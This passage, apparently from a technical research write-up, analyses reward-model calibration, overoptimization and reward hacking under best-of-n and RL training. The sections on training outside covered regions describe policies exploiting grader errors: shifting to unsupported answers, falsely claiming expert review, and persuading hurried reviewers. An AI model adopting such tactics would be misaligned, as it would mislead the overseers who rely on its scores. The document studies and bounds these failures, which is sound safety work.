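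1. E_new[1{f = v} · (Y − v) | x] = E[w · 1{f = v} · (Y − v) | x], by the reweighting identity for one prompt.
2. The right side equals u(x, v) · E[1{f = v} · (Y − v) | x], because w is u(x, v) for every response that scores v.
3. This is zero, because the grader was calibrated within the prompt.

Best-of-n is a policy of this kind if it breaks ties at random. Let F(v) be the share of reference responses to x that score v or less, and F(v⁻) the share that score less than v. The winning response scores v with probability F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ. Every response with that score has the same density ratio, which is this probability divided by the share of reference responses that score v. Policy A in the table is best-of-10, assuming that every prompt has the same mix of responses, since the chance that at least one of ten draws scores 0.9 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

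The ideal KL-penalized policy qualifies too. Its density ratio is exp(f(x, y)/β)/Z(x), which depends only on the prompt and the score.

For both methods, the approval rate equals the average score of the chosen responses. That average cannot fall as n grows or β shrinks, so the approval rate cannot fall and overoptimization is impossible. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under best-of-n, so their proxies were not calibrated within each prompt, and no order-preserving rescaling of the scores would have made them so.

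Calibration averaged over all prompts is too weak for this result. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 30% of responses score 0.9 and reviewers approve 96% of those. On hard prompts, 10% score 0.9 and reviewers approve 72%. Overall, reviewers approve 90% of responses scored 0.9, so the grader is calibrated at that score. Best-of-10 selects a response scored 0.9 for 97% of easy prompts and 65% of hard ones. Hard prompts now make up a larger share of the selected responses scored 0.9, so the approval rate at that score drops to 86%.

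Checking calibration prompt by prompt would take many labelled responses to each prompt, but best-of-n allows a method that needs fewer labels. If there are no ties, a short derivation gives w = n · tⁿ⁻¹, where t is the fraction of reference responses to the same prompt that score lower. A developer can therefore use bands of t as groups, and w will be close to a weighted sum of the group indicators if the top bands are much narrower than 1/n. Estimating t requires scoring more reference responses but no human labels, though each narrow top band still needs labelled examples for the fit.

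### The optimizer's curse

The result about selection by score has a counterpart in decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will average 0.85 even though the chosen option is worth zero.

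The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, up from 0.22 in the original, and 0.21 when they lie two apart, up from 0.05.

"Unbiased" here means that for a given true value, the estimates average out to that value. Calibration means that for a given score, the true values average out to that score. Only calibration survives selection. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each raw estimate with the expected true value given the data. If the choice depends only on those same data, the chosen option's expected value equals its score, so there is no expected disappointment. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar article published a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both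 articles use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much the true values vary and shrinks the noisy estimates accordingly.

In one example, the true values of three options and the errors in their estimates are all normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest raw estimate averages 1.20, but the chosen option is worth only 0.60 on average. The remedy halves every estimate, so the same option is chosen and its estimate now averages 0.60, matching its true value. Here recalibration improves the forecast without changing the choice, as an order-preserving recalibration does for best-of-n.

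The remedy works only if the score accounts for everything that guides the selection of responses. If a grader is calibrated within each prompt, its score equals the expected verdict given the prompt and the score, so selecting by those two alone does not make verdicts worse than predicted. Policy B also selects for unsupported claims, and given that selection, the expected verdict at a score of 0.9 is only 0.18. Reinforcement learning does not sort finished responses by score, so nothing limits it to selecting by prompt and score.

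### When the density ratio lies outside the span

If the developer never lists unsupported answers as a group, no weighted sum of cells reproduces policy B's density ratio. Write w = s + r, where s is the closest weighted sum, with weights c_j, and r is the missing part. The first result limits the contribution of s, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that of r:

|E_new[Y − f]| ≤ α · Σ|c_j| + √E[r²] · √E[(m − f)²].

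A short derivation again shows that the second term is the size of the missing part, r, times the size of the grader's pointwise error. For policy B, the closest weighted sum gives the whole 0.9 cell a weight of 6.5. That leaves r = 13.5 for unsupported answers and −1.5 for plain ones, so the size of the missing part, √E[r²], is 1.42. The pointwise error has size 0.076, so the second term is 0.108, which equals policy B's entire error. The calibrated cells contribute nothing because their average residuals are all zero.

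In general, the missing part does harm only to the extent that it is correlated with the grader's error. For example, a policy can drift toward shorter sentences without changing the average residual if the grader is no more wrong about short sentences than about long ones. In the example, the two are perfectly correlated because only two kinds of answer share the cell.

Ye and Li's theorem has a similar extra term, which multiplies the distance between w and the calibrated class by a constant that bounds the scores and the approval rates. In its simplest form, with that constant set to 1, the term for policy B is 2 × 1.42 ≈ 2.8. No average residual can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out. Using the grader's error instead of the size of its scores gives a tighter bound that improves as the grader becomes more accurate.

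A developer can estimate the missing part more directly than a survey statistician can, because both policies assign an explicit probability to every response. The developer can therefore compute the ratio w for each output in the calibration sample. Regressing w on the cell indicators gives s, and the residual is r. The estimate is unreliable when a few outputs with very large ratios dominate, since the sample may contain none of them.

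The pointwise error is harder to estimate, because m can't be determined from a single verdict. The Brier score equals E[(m − f)²] plus a term for reviewers' disagreement about the same output, so the size of the pointwise error is at most the square root of the Brier score. With a Brier score of 0.16, this ceiling is 0.4 and the extra term for policy B becomes 0.57, five times the true error. A small value can therefore confirm that a policy has barely left the span, but a large one doesn't show that the grader has failed.

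### A guarantee for every policy

A correction that limits the average error under every policy would have to account for the grader's worst errors. For a single prompt, the largest average error that any policy can produce equals the grader's largest pointwise error |m − f| on that prompt, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, and a policy that always writes the response with the largest error attains that value. If the mix of prompts can also change, the limit is the largest pointwise error over all prompt-response pairs. If the mix is fixed, a policy that inflates scores as much as possible can reach an average error equal to the largest overestimate on each prompt, averaged over prompts.

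So guaranteeing an average error below 0.05 for every policy and every mix of prompts is the same as guaranteeing that the grader is within 0.05 of the true approval chance on every output. Calibration then adds nothing beyond accuracy. In the example, the worst policy produces only unsupported answers, which score 0.9 but are approved 18% of the time. This policy need not be far from the reference policy: if every prompt has the same mix of answers, the KL divergence between them is log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, less than the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000.

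Theorems that guarantee accuracy on many distributions at once need correspondingly strong assumptions. Deng and colleagues bound the squared gap between the predictor and the true average outcome on a new distribution, but the bound is small only if the function class contains good approximations of both that true average and the density ratio. A developer would already need something close to an accurate grader to know that the bound is small.

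Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that multicalibration over a sufficiently rich class brings the squared error within 3γ of the best possible on every distribution the class covers. This requires a multicalibration error of at most γ⁶/(256m²), where m is the number of score levels, not the approval chance. For ten levels and an excess error of 0.03 (γ = 0.01), the limit is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Their definition squares the residuals, so the average residuals can be only around 6 × 10⁻⁹, and estimating even one average that precisely would take more than 10¹⁵ labels. The condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but nobody could collect enough human verdicts to meet it.

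### When the verdicts themselves change

Everything so far assumes that m(x, y) stays the same. Kim and colleagues call this assumption "ignorability", and machine-learning researchers call a change that satisfies it "covariate shift". The assumption can fail if reviewers adopt stricter guidelines, or if they start rating a phrase lower because they now see it in every response.

Suppose reviewers used to approve a certain answer 98% of the time and the grader scores it 0.98, but under new guidelines they approve it 80% of the time. If the policy has not changed, w is 1 everywhere and the reweighting identity predicts no new error, but the grader's score is now 18 points too high. Adding more groups defined by prompts and responses can't help, because neither the prompt nor the response has changed.

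The identity extends to this case if the density ratio may depend on the verdict as well as the output. In the example, approvals of the answer become 0.80/0.98 ≈ 0.82 times as common and rejections 0.20/0.02 = 10 times as common. Weighting the old verdicts by these ratios gives the correct average residual, −0.18. Covering such a change in advance would therefore require groups defined jointly by outputs and verdicts. Wu and colleagues study what multicalibration over such groups can achieve.

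When groups are defined by outputs alone, the true approval chance m always satisfies the requirement, but when groups also depend on the verdict, there may be no grader that does. In the group of all approved outputs, for example, every residual is 1 − f, which is positive unless the score f is exactly 1. In the group of rejected outputs, every residual is negative unless the score is 0. A grader can therefore be calibrated on both groups only if its score always equals the verdict, which is impossible when reviewers disagree about the same output.

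Wu and colleagues prove a more modest guarantee for cases where a suitable grader exists. If the class contains the joint density ratio of every distribution of interest, then no rescaling of the scores can lower the squared error on any of those distributions by more than 2√α. At α = 0.01, rescaling could still lower the error by up to 0.2, so α must be much smaller for the guarantee to be useful. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the scores are informative, because a constant score can satisfy it if the overall approval rate never changes.

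They also identify the largest class of joint groups that a given calibrated grader can satisfy. This class contains the weighted sums of density ratios for distributions on which no rescaling would improve the grader's scores. The stricter guidelines fall outside it because lowering the answer's score from 0.98 to 0.80 would improve the score under those guidelines, and a single score can't match two different approval rates for the same answer.

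A grader can rely on features whose relation to approval is stable. If two teams of reviewers agree about factual errors but disagree about length, a score based only on factual errors may be calibrated for both teams, though it ignores length, which both care about. Finding such features requires verdicts from both teams, so this approach can prepare a grader for differences among reviewers already in the data, but not for guidelines not yet written.

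## How training carries the policy outside what was covered

Nothing in ordinary training keeps the policy's density ratio within the span of the cells. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, and it can do this in five ways that make the grader's average score stop matching the approval rate. These often occur together, but each has its own cause and warning sign. The examples with easy and hard prompts or plain and unsupported answers are constructed, so their numbers show how large an effect can be, not how often it occurs.

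### Few labels behind the highest scores

Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring of n responses, so its result depends mostly on high scores, where the developer has the fewest labels. If no scores tie, the chance that the winner comes from the top share δ of the reference policy's scores for that prompt is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. The table shows this chance alongside a calibration sample of 10,000 labels, assuming that every prompt has the same score distribution and that the true approval rate is 0.9 in each band.

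| Band of scores | Labels in the band | Standard error of its approval rate | Picks, n = 10 | Picks, n = 64 | Picks, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 65% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Top 1% | 100 | 0.03 | 10% | 47% | 100% |
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 0.09 | 1% | 6% | 63% |

Best-of-1,000 takes about 63% of its picks from the top 0.1% of scores, where the fit had about 10 labels. The standard error there is near 0.1, so the developer can hardly tell a true approval rate of 0.9 from one of 0.7. An absolute tolerance of α = 0.01 doesn't help, because it permits any error in a cell with a share of 0.001.

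Selection also turns noise in the calibration sample into bias, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a correction sets each cell's score to its observed approval rate, and the top five cells each have 10 labels and a true approval rate of 0.9. There is an 88% chance that reviewers approved all 10 responses in at least one of these cells, which then scores 1.0. Training favours that cell, although it is no better than the other four.

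Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe best-of-n with a single curve. Let Q(u) be the approval rate of responses at quantile u of the reference policy's scores for the same prompt. The approval rate of the selected responses is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du.

They prove that V can fall as n grows only if Q turns downward somewhere. They also show that changing Q only within the top share δ changes V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A defect in the top 0.1% can therefore lower V by at most 0.4 percentage points at n = 4 but by up to 63 points at n = 1,000, so a test at small n would miss it.

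Whether Q turns downward depends on the grader's largest errors. Gui and colleagues find that when the score is the true quality plus independent noise, best-of-n keeps improving if the noise is normally distributed and plateaus if the noise has exponential tails. With heavier tails, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, so the selected responses are no better than average. Even with normal noise, the selected responses can be worse than randomly chosen ones if the errors are largest for bad responses.

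Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the decline sets in. They assume that correct and incorrect answers have normally distributed scores with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the wider spread, accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

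n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is about 260. The formula gives only a leading-order approximation of the best n. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise attributes overoptimization mainly to errors among high-scoring responses, and finds that results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence before the win rate collapses.

Top-scored responses seldom seem to be worse than average at modest n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was worse than the average response, and all six were on the same programming benchmark. In one of the six, which used the reward model Nemotron-340B, accuracy fell 7.6 percentage points between n = 1 and n = 32. But the test had only 32 responses per prompt, too few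 to show anything about the top 0.1%.

A developer can detect when the policy's scores fall where calibration labels are sparse, without collecting new verdicts. For each response the policy produces, the developer counts the labeled calibration responses that score at least as high. In the example, the median count is 5,000 for the reference policy and 7 for best-of-1,000.

### A changing mix at one score

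More labels at high scores do not help if different kinds of response get the same score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of responses that an evaluator scores alike, and gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument with the same score. In the invented 0.9 cell, which is one such class, reviewers approve 98% of the plain answers and 18% of the unsupported ones.

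If training continues past policy B until every response scores 0.9 and 80% are unsupported, the approval rate is 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.34. The score is then too high by 0.56. With a tolerance of α = 0.01, the fit had left a violation of 0.0072 for the unsupported answers. Those answers have grown from 1% to 80% of outputs, which multiplies the violation by 80, to 0.576. Plain answers, now 2.2 times as common, offset 0.016 of that, leaving 0.56.

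If every prompt has the same mix, this policy is 3.7 nats from the reference policy. Moving all outputs to a score of 0.9 accounts for 2.3 nats, and changing the mix at that score accounts for the other 1.4. Changing the mix earns no extra reward, because both kinds of answer have the same score. The ideal KL-penalized policy, which selects by score alone, would leave the mix as it was and keep a 90% approval rate. Real training can behave differently for several reasons.

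A correction may group scores into coarse bins, treating everything from 0.85 to 0.95 as one level, while the policy trains on the unrounded scores. Going from one unsupported answer for every nine plain ones to four for every plain one multiplies the odds of an unsupported answer by 36. With β = 0.01, a score advantage of 0.036 for unsupported answers is enough to do that, and both kinds of answer can still score within the same bin. Narrower bins would expose the difference, but each would contain fewer labels.

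Training also carries the policy outside what was covered because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. If confident wording raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 on some prompts, the updates for those prompts also make it more likely on prompts where it doesn't raise the score. At β = 0.01, the extra 1.4 nats of KL divergence lower the training objective by only 0.014. If the policy can't limit confident wording to the prompts where it helps, using it everywhere still improves the objective as long as the average score rises by more than 0.014.

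Real graders favour certain styles. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), as well as biases toward the styles of particular models. Gans models such a bias as a spurious feature that adds to the reward. At β = 0.01, a feature that adds 0.05 to the score multiplies a response's odds by 148.

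The reward also does nothing to preserve the mix of approved answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses rewards of 0 or 1, under which a policy that repeats one approved answer earns as much as one that keeps the full variety. As the KL penalty's weight β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to approved answers, with their relative proportions unchanged. A real network may be unable to represent that ideal, and at small β the objective then favours whichever available policy earns slightly more reward. In an example with five possible outputs, the objective ranks a policy with 98% approved answers above one with 93%, although the first misplaces 54% of its probability relative to the ideal and the second only 7%.

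The KL penalty only weakly limits this. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual penalty penalizes a policy for writing what the reference policy would rarely write, but not for dropping valid responses. A policy can therefore narrow its output to a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already used them.

Training can also favour some outputs over others that earn the same reward. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study a simple policy with one adjustable number, a logit, for each output. Under gradient training without a KL penalty, an output's logit grows in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so among outputs with equal rewards, the likelier ones pull ahead. Suppose the unsupported answers share one stock wording with a probability of 1%,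 the plain answers are spread over 900 wordings with 0.01% each, and all of them earn the same above-average reward. The stock wording's logit then grows 100 times as fast as that of each plain wording. If the plain answers shared a stock wording instead, the drift would favour them.

Experiments with random rewards confirm that a policy can change a great deal even when its reward is unrelated to quality. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems with randomly assigned rewards. In one set of 16 runs, accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the best run reached 80%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward signals, cites work in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark with random rewards and 29.1 points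 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models in the same work improved little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Because the gains were improvements in accuracy, they are not evidence that a policy will drift toward errors.

The density ratio can be used to check for movement within a score level. If a policy selects by score alone, all responses to the same prompt that get the same score have the same ratio. In the example, the ratio is 2.2 for plain answers and 80 for unsupported ones. Real policies also change their wording in harmless ways, so some spread in the ratio is normal. The spread becomes a concern when the responses with high ratios share a style or a type of claim.

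### Prompts of different difficulty

In the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, best-of-10 selection by score lowered the approval rate at 0.9 only slightly, from 90% to 86%. Stronger selection can lower it much further. Suppose again that half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 30% of the reference policy's responses score 0.9, and reviewers approve 93% of those. On hard prompts, only 1% score 0.9, and reviewers reject them all, because a response gets that score only by exploiting a grader error. The pooled approval rate at 0.9 is 0.30 × 0.93 / 0.31 = 90%, so the grader is calibrated at that score.

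Best-of-10 reduces the approval rate for responses scored 0.9 to 85%. Best-of-1,000 finds a response with that score for nearly every prompt, so half of the responses it picks answer hard prompts, and the approval rate drops to 46.5%. The rate can't fall further in this example because hard prompts never make up more than half of the fixed mix.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect because the constant Z(x) in the ideal policy differs from prompt to prompt. If 0.9 is the highest score, then as β approaches zero the density ratio of a response with that score approaches 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3 on an easy prompt and 1/0.01 = 100 on a hard one. Training therefore gives the same score about thirty times as much weight on the hard prompt, where the score is rare and, in this example, wrong.

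Calibration is especially likely to break for graders trained on comparisons. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons identify only differences between rewards. Each comparison also concerns a single prompt, so the scores for different prompts can be offset by different constants. A developer who converts these scores into probabilities with a single curve may therefore assign the same probability to excellent answers to some prompts and mediocre answers to others. Gui and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking responses within each prompt, which works because best-of-n gives each rank the same weight on every prompt.

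A developer can watch for this shift by recording how often the reference policy reached a score of 0.9 on each prompt. In the example, prompts where it rarely reached 0.9 account for 3% of the reference policy's responses at that score, but half of the responses at that score that best-of-1,000 selects.

### Responses missing from the calibration data

Some responses are so unlikely under the reference policy that the calibration sample contains none. Suppose one response in a million falsely states that an expert has checked the answer, and the grader scores such responses very highly. A sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing one. A reinforcement-learning run with 5.3 million responses, like DeepSeek's, would produce about five such responses even if the policy never changed, and each would receive a large reward.

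Once the policy makes this claim in half its responses, those responses have a density ratio of 500,000. The policy's KL divergence is then about 6.2 nats, not much more than the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,000. Wang and colleagues describe a general pattern in which strong optimization moves a policy into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Gao and colleagues explain most of the decline in their gold scores the same way.

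A language model usually gives every possible response some probability, so the reweighting identity still holds in theory. In practice, the sample has no responses of the kind that training makes common, and so no residuals for them to reweight. If a kind of response never appears in a sample of 10,000, its true share is probably below 0.03%. If training then raises that share from 0.03% to 50%, those responses become more than 1,600 times as common.

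*Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that a policy too weak to produce the response that triggers a grader's error cannot exploit that error. The review also reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The risk of reward hacking therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the grader.

The average density ratio over the fit distribution is 1. If half of the new policy's output is a kind of response that the calibration sample lacks, the average ratio in that sample is about 0.5. For long responses, a few rare and very large ratios often make up much of the true average, so the sample average can be low even after harmless changes. A low value is still a good reason to read the responses that the reference policy was least likely to generate.

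### Reviewers who change their verdicts

A policy can also affect the people whose verdicts the grader predicts. Wang and colleagues note that a policy trained on human feedback can exploit surface features that reliably won approval, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. As these features become more common, reviewers may trust them more and check less. The same response can then receive a different verdict than it would have before, which breaks the assumption behind the reweighting identity.

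When 80% of a policy's answers are unsupported, careful reviewers approve 18% of those answers. If hurried reviewers who have grown used to the style approve 80% of them, the recorded approval rate is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 84%, although careful review would give 34%. A grader that scores every response 0.9 would then appear to be 6 points too high when it is 56 points too high. Refitting it to the hurried verdicts would remove the 6 points and leave the other 50. Wang and colleagues call this kind of feedback between policy and evaluator co-adaptation, and warn that it can make shared blind spots permanent.

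New labels would expose the other four problems, but here the labels are wrong. One sign is a growing gap between quick verdicts and slower, more careful ones on the same responses. Developers can also mix old responses into the reviewers' work. If the approval rate for those has changed, reviewers have changed their standards. If only the new responses show a gap between quick and careful verdicts, the policy has probably learned what persuades hurried reviewers. Measuring how often this happens with real raters requires studies that check a policy's own outputs.

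### The side-information correction after the shift

Alur and colleagues' method adds a human judgment to the prediction. To see whether this solves the problem in the 0.9 cell, suppose reviewers skim each response and flag those that seem unsupported. They flag 90% of the unsupported answers and 5% of the plain ones. Assume also that, among answers of the same kind, a flag doesn't help predict the careful verdict.

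The reference policy's 1,000 responses scored 0.9 consist of 900 plain answers and 100 unsupported ones. Reviewers flag 45 of the plain answers and 90 of the unsupported ones. Careful review approves 98% of plain answers and 18% of unsupported ones, so it approves (45 × 0.98 + 90 × 0.18) / 135 = 44.7% of the flagged responses and 97.1% of the rest. A regression on the flag replaces the score of 0.9 with 0.447 for flagged responses and 0.971 for the others. The table shows what happens to these fitted scores when unsupported answers grow from 10% to 80% of the responses originally scored 0.9.

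| | Share before | Fitted score | Share after | True approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13.5% | 0.447 | 73% | 0.191 |
| Not flagged | 86.5% | 0.971 | 27% | 0.743 |

The corrected scores average 0.73 × 0.447 + 0.27 × 0.971 ≈ 0.59, while the approval rate is 0.34. The correction has reduced the gap from 0.56 to about 0.25, and flagged responses account for three quarters of what remains.

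The reviewers are as accurate as before, but the mix of responses they flag has changed. Under the reference policy, one flagged response in three was a plain answer flagged by mistake, and the fitted score of 0.447 includes credit for those. Under the new policy, only about one in 73 is a plain answer. Unsupported answers that reviewers miss have risen from about 1% of the unflagged responses to 30%. The flag split one mixed cell into two smaller cells that are also mixed, and the policy has changed the mix in both. Only a perfect flag would have closed the gap, because each new cell would then contain one kind of answer.

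The flag rate does show that something has changed, since it rises from 13.5% to 73% before anyone collects a careful verdict. A developer who knows how often reviewers flag each kind of answer can also use it to work out the new mix. If a share s of the answers is unsupported, the expected flag rate is 0.05 + 0.85s, so a rate of 73% gives s = 0.8. Averaging the known approval rates of 98% for supported answers and 18% for unsupported ones, weighted by this mix, gives the correct overall approval rate of 0.34.

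That calculation fails if the policy learns to write unsupported answers that reviewers overlook. If reviewers flag only 45% of unsupported answers and nothing else changes, the overall flag rate is 37%. The developer would then infer that 38% of the answers are unsupported and that the approval rate is 68%. The corrected scores would average 0.78, while the true approval rate would still be 0.34.

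## Limiting how far the policy may move between refits

A grader's errors do little harm while the outputs that trigger them stay rare. A developer can therefore leave the grader as it is and limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. If the average residual over the fit distribution is zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound used earlier for the missing part of the density ratio also works for the policy's whole movement:

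|E_new[Y − f]| ≤ √χ² · √E[(m − f)²].

Here χ² = E[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the reference policy. For policy B, χ² is 5.4 and the second factor, the pointwise error, is 0.076, so the bound is 0.18. The actual error is 0.108. Limiting χ² to at most 1 would keep the average residual at or below 0.076 for every policy within the limit, including those whose density ratio lies outside the span of the cells.

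### Why a KL limit gives weaker control

Most developers instead limit KL divergence, which is the average of log w over the new policy's outputs. The χ² divergence is the average of w over the same outputs, minus 1. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that the KL penalty on an output grows only linearly with log w, while the χ² penalty grows exponentially with it.

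For example, the policy that falsely claims expert review in half its responses has a KL divergence close to that of best-of-1,000, but its χ² is about 250,000, compared with about 500 for best-of-1,000.

The next table shows how large the average error can get within each limit. It assumes a grader that scores a small share of the reference policy's outputs too high by 1 and scores everything else correctly. The last two columns give the largest share of overscored outputs that a new policy can produce within each limit.

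| Share under the reference policy | Size of pointwise error | KL limit of 1 nat | χ² limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 15.6% | 1.01% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 6.8% | 0.01% |

Making the error 10,000 times rarer reduces the worst case a hundredfold under the χ² limit, but by only a little more than half under the KL limit. A developer who removes most of a grader's errors therefore gets little extra protection from a KL limit if a few large errors remain.

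### A guaranteed gain from correlation

A small average residual means that the score is honest, but a developer also wants to know whether the policy has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the true reward over the reference policy's outputs, and measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then

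true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · (score gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)).

The proof is short:

1. Standardize both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call the standardized score S and the standardized true reward T.
2. Under the reference policy, S − ρT has mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ².
3. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of S − ρT under the new policy is at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²). Rearranging gives the bound.

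If the correlation ρ is 0.8, √(1 − ρ²) is 0.6. A score gain of 1 at χ² = 1 then guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. A larger score gain of 1.5 at χ² = 9 doesn't guarantee any true gain, because 1.5 − 0.6 × 3 is negative.

The first of these cases is also the best possible at that divergence, because the score gain can never exceed √χ². Movement that doesn't raise the score lowers the guarantee, which is positive only if the policy achieves more than 60% of that maximum gain.

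Best-of-n moves the policy efficiently, but its guarantee disappears quickly as n grows. If no scores tie, its χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The table assumes that scores have the same normal distribution on every prompt and that ρ = 0.8. Its fifth column gives the true gain if the score and the true reward are jointly normal, a favourable case in which selection never lowers the expected true reward.

| n | KL, nats | χ² | Score gain | True gain, jointly normal | Guaranteed true gain |
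|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 31 | 2.34 | 1.88 | none |

The guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.45 near n = 5 and falls to zero by n = 22. With a better grader, whose correlation ρ is 0.95, best-of-64 still has a guaranteed gain of 0.63. This is one way multicalibration and a limit on movement work together, since a correction that makes the grader more accurate on the reference policy's outputs can raise ρ.

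To use the bound, a developer needs a value for ρ, which depends on the approval chance m, and nobody can observe m directly. The proof also works with the verdict Y as the true reward, because w depends only on the output. Individual verdicts are noisy, which lowers the correlation and weakens the guarantee, but the developer can estimate this correlation from the calibration labels.

The bound can also fail to guarantee improvement when improvement is possible. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound guarantees no improvement for any policy. They therefore rely on experiments to show that training with a χ² penalty can raise the true reward.

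In their language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the score. The base policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five runs. The 0.13 difference between the penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. Both penalty results also use the best strength tested, which would be harder for a developer to identify without the true reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some penalty helps, but only weak evidence that χ² is better than KL.

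Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish penalizing changes in how a policy chooses its actions from penalizing changes in the situations those choices lead to. The two penalties are equivalent when the policy writes a single response to a prompt, but they can differ greatly when it acts over many steps. In insulin dosing, for example, a small change in each dose can add up to a very different glucose level. In a simulation of this task, penalizing changes in the choice of action did not improve on the base policy even at the best penalty strength, while penalizing changes in the resulting states and actions reduced the loss from 72,600 to 47,600.

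### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit can fail completely if the grader's errors have no upper bound. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

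The construction slightly raises the probability of extreme outputs. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy produces such outputs with probability 1/t. These outputs raise the average score by at least about 1, whatever the value of t. As t increases from 1,000 to 1 million, the KL divergence falls from 0.013 to 0.00003 nats, while χ² rises from about 1,000 to 1 million. A χ² limit would therefore exclude these policies, all of which a KL limit would allow.

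Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that the ideal KL-penalized policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models probably violate it. For example, a grader that overrates confident answers makes larger errors on answers that are confidently wrong.

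Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the best of these in 1% of its outputs would be about 13 nats from Llama, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, but they describe the scores, not the errors, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

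A grader that outputs a probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the extreme result doesn't apply to it. A developer can lose this protection by training on the log-odds of the score, which have no upper limit. Even with bounded scores, a KL limit of 1 nat allows the error shares of 7% to 16% in the earlier table.

### How large a budget the preference data can support

None of these bounds takes account of how many labels the grader learned from. Aouad and colleagues add this by modelling training as a search among responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards of standard deviation σ. If the grader learns from M comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of K nats, they prove that

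true gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The overlap p, the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt, measures how well the data carry over between prompts.

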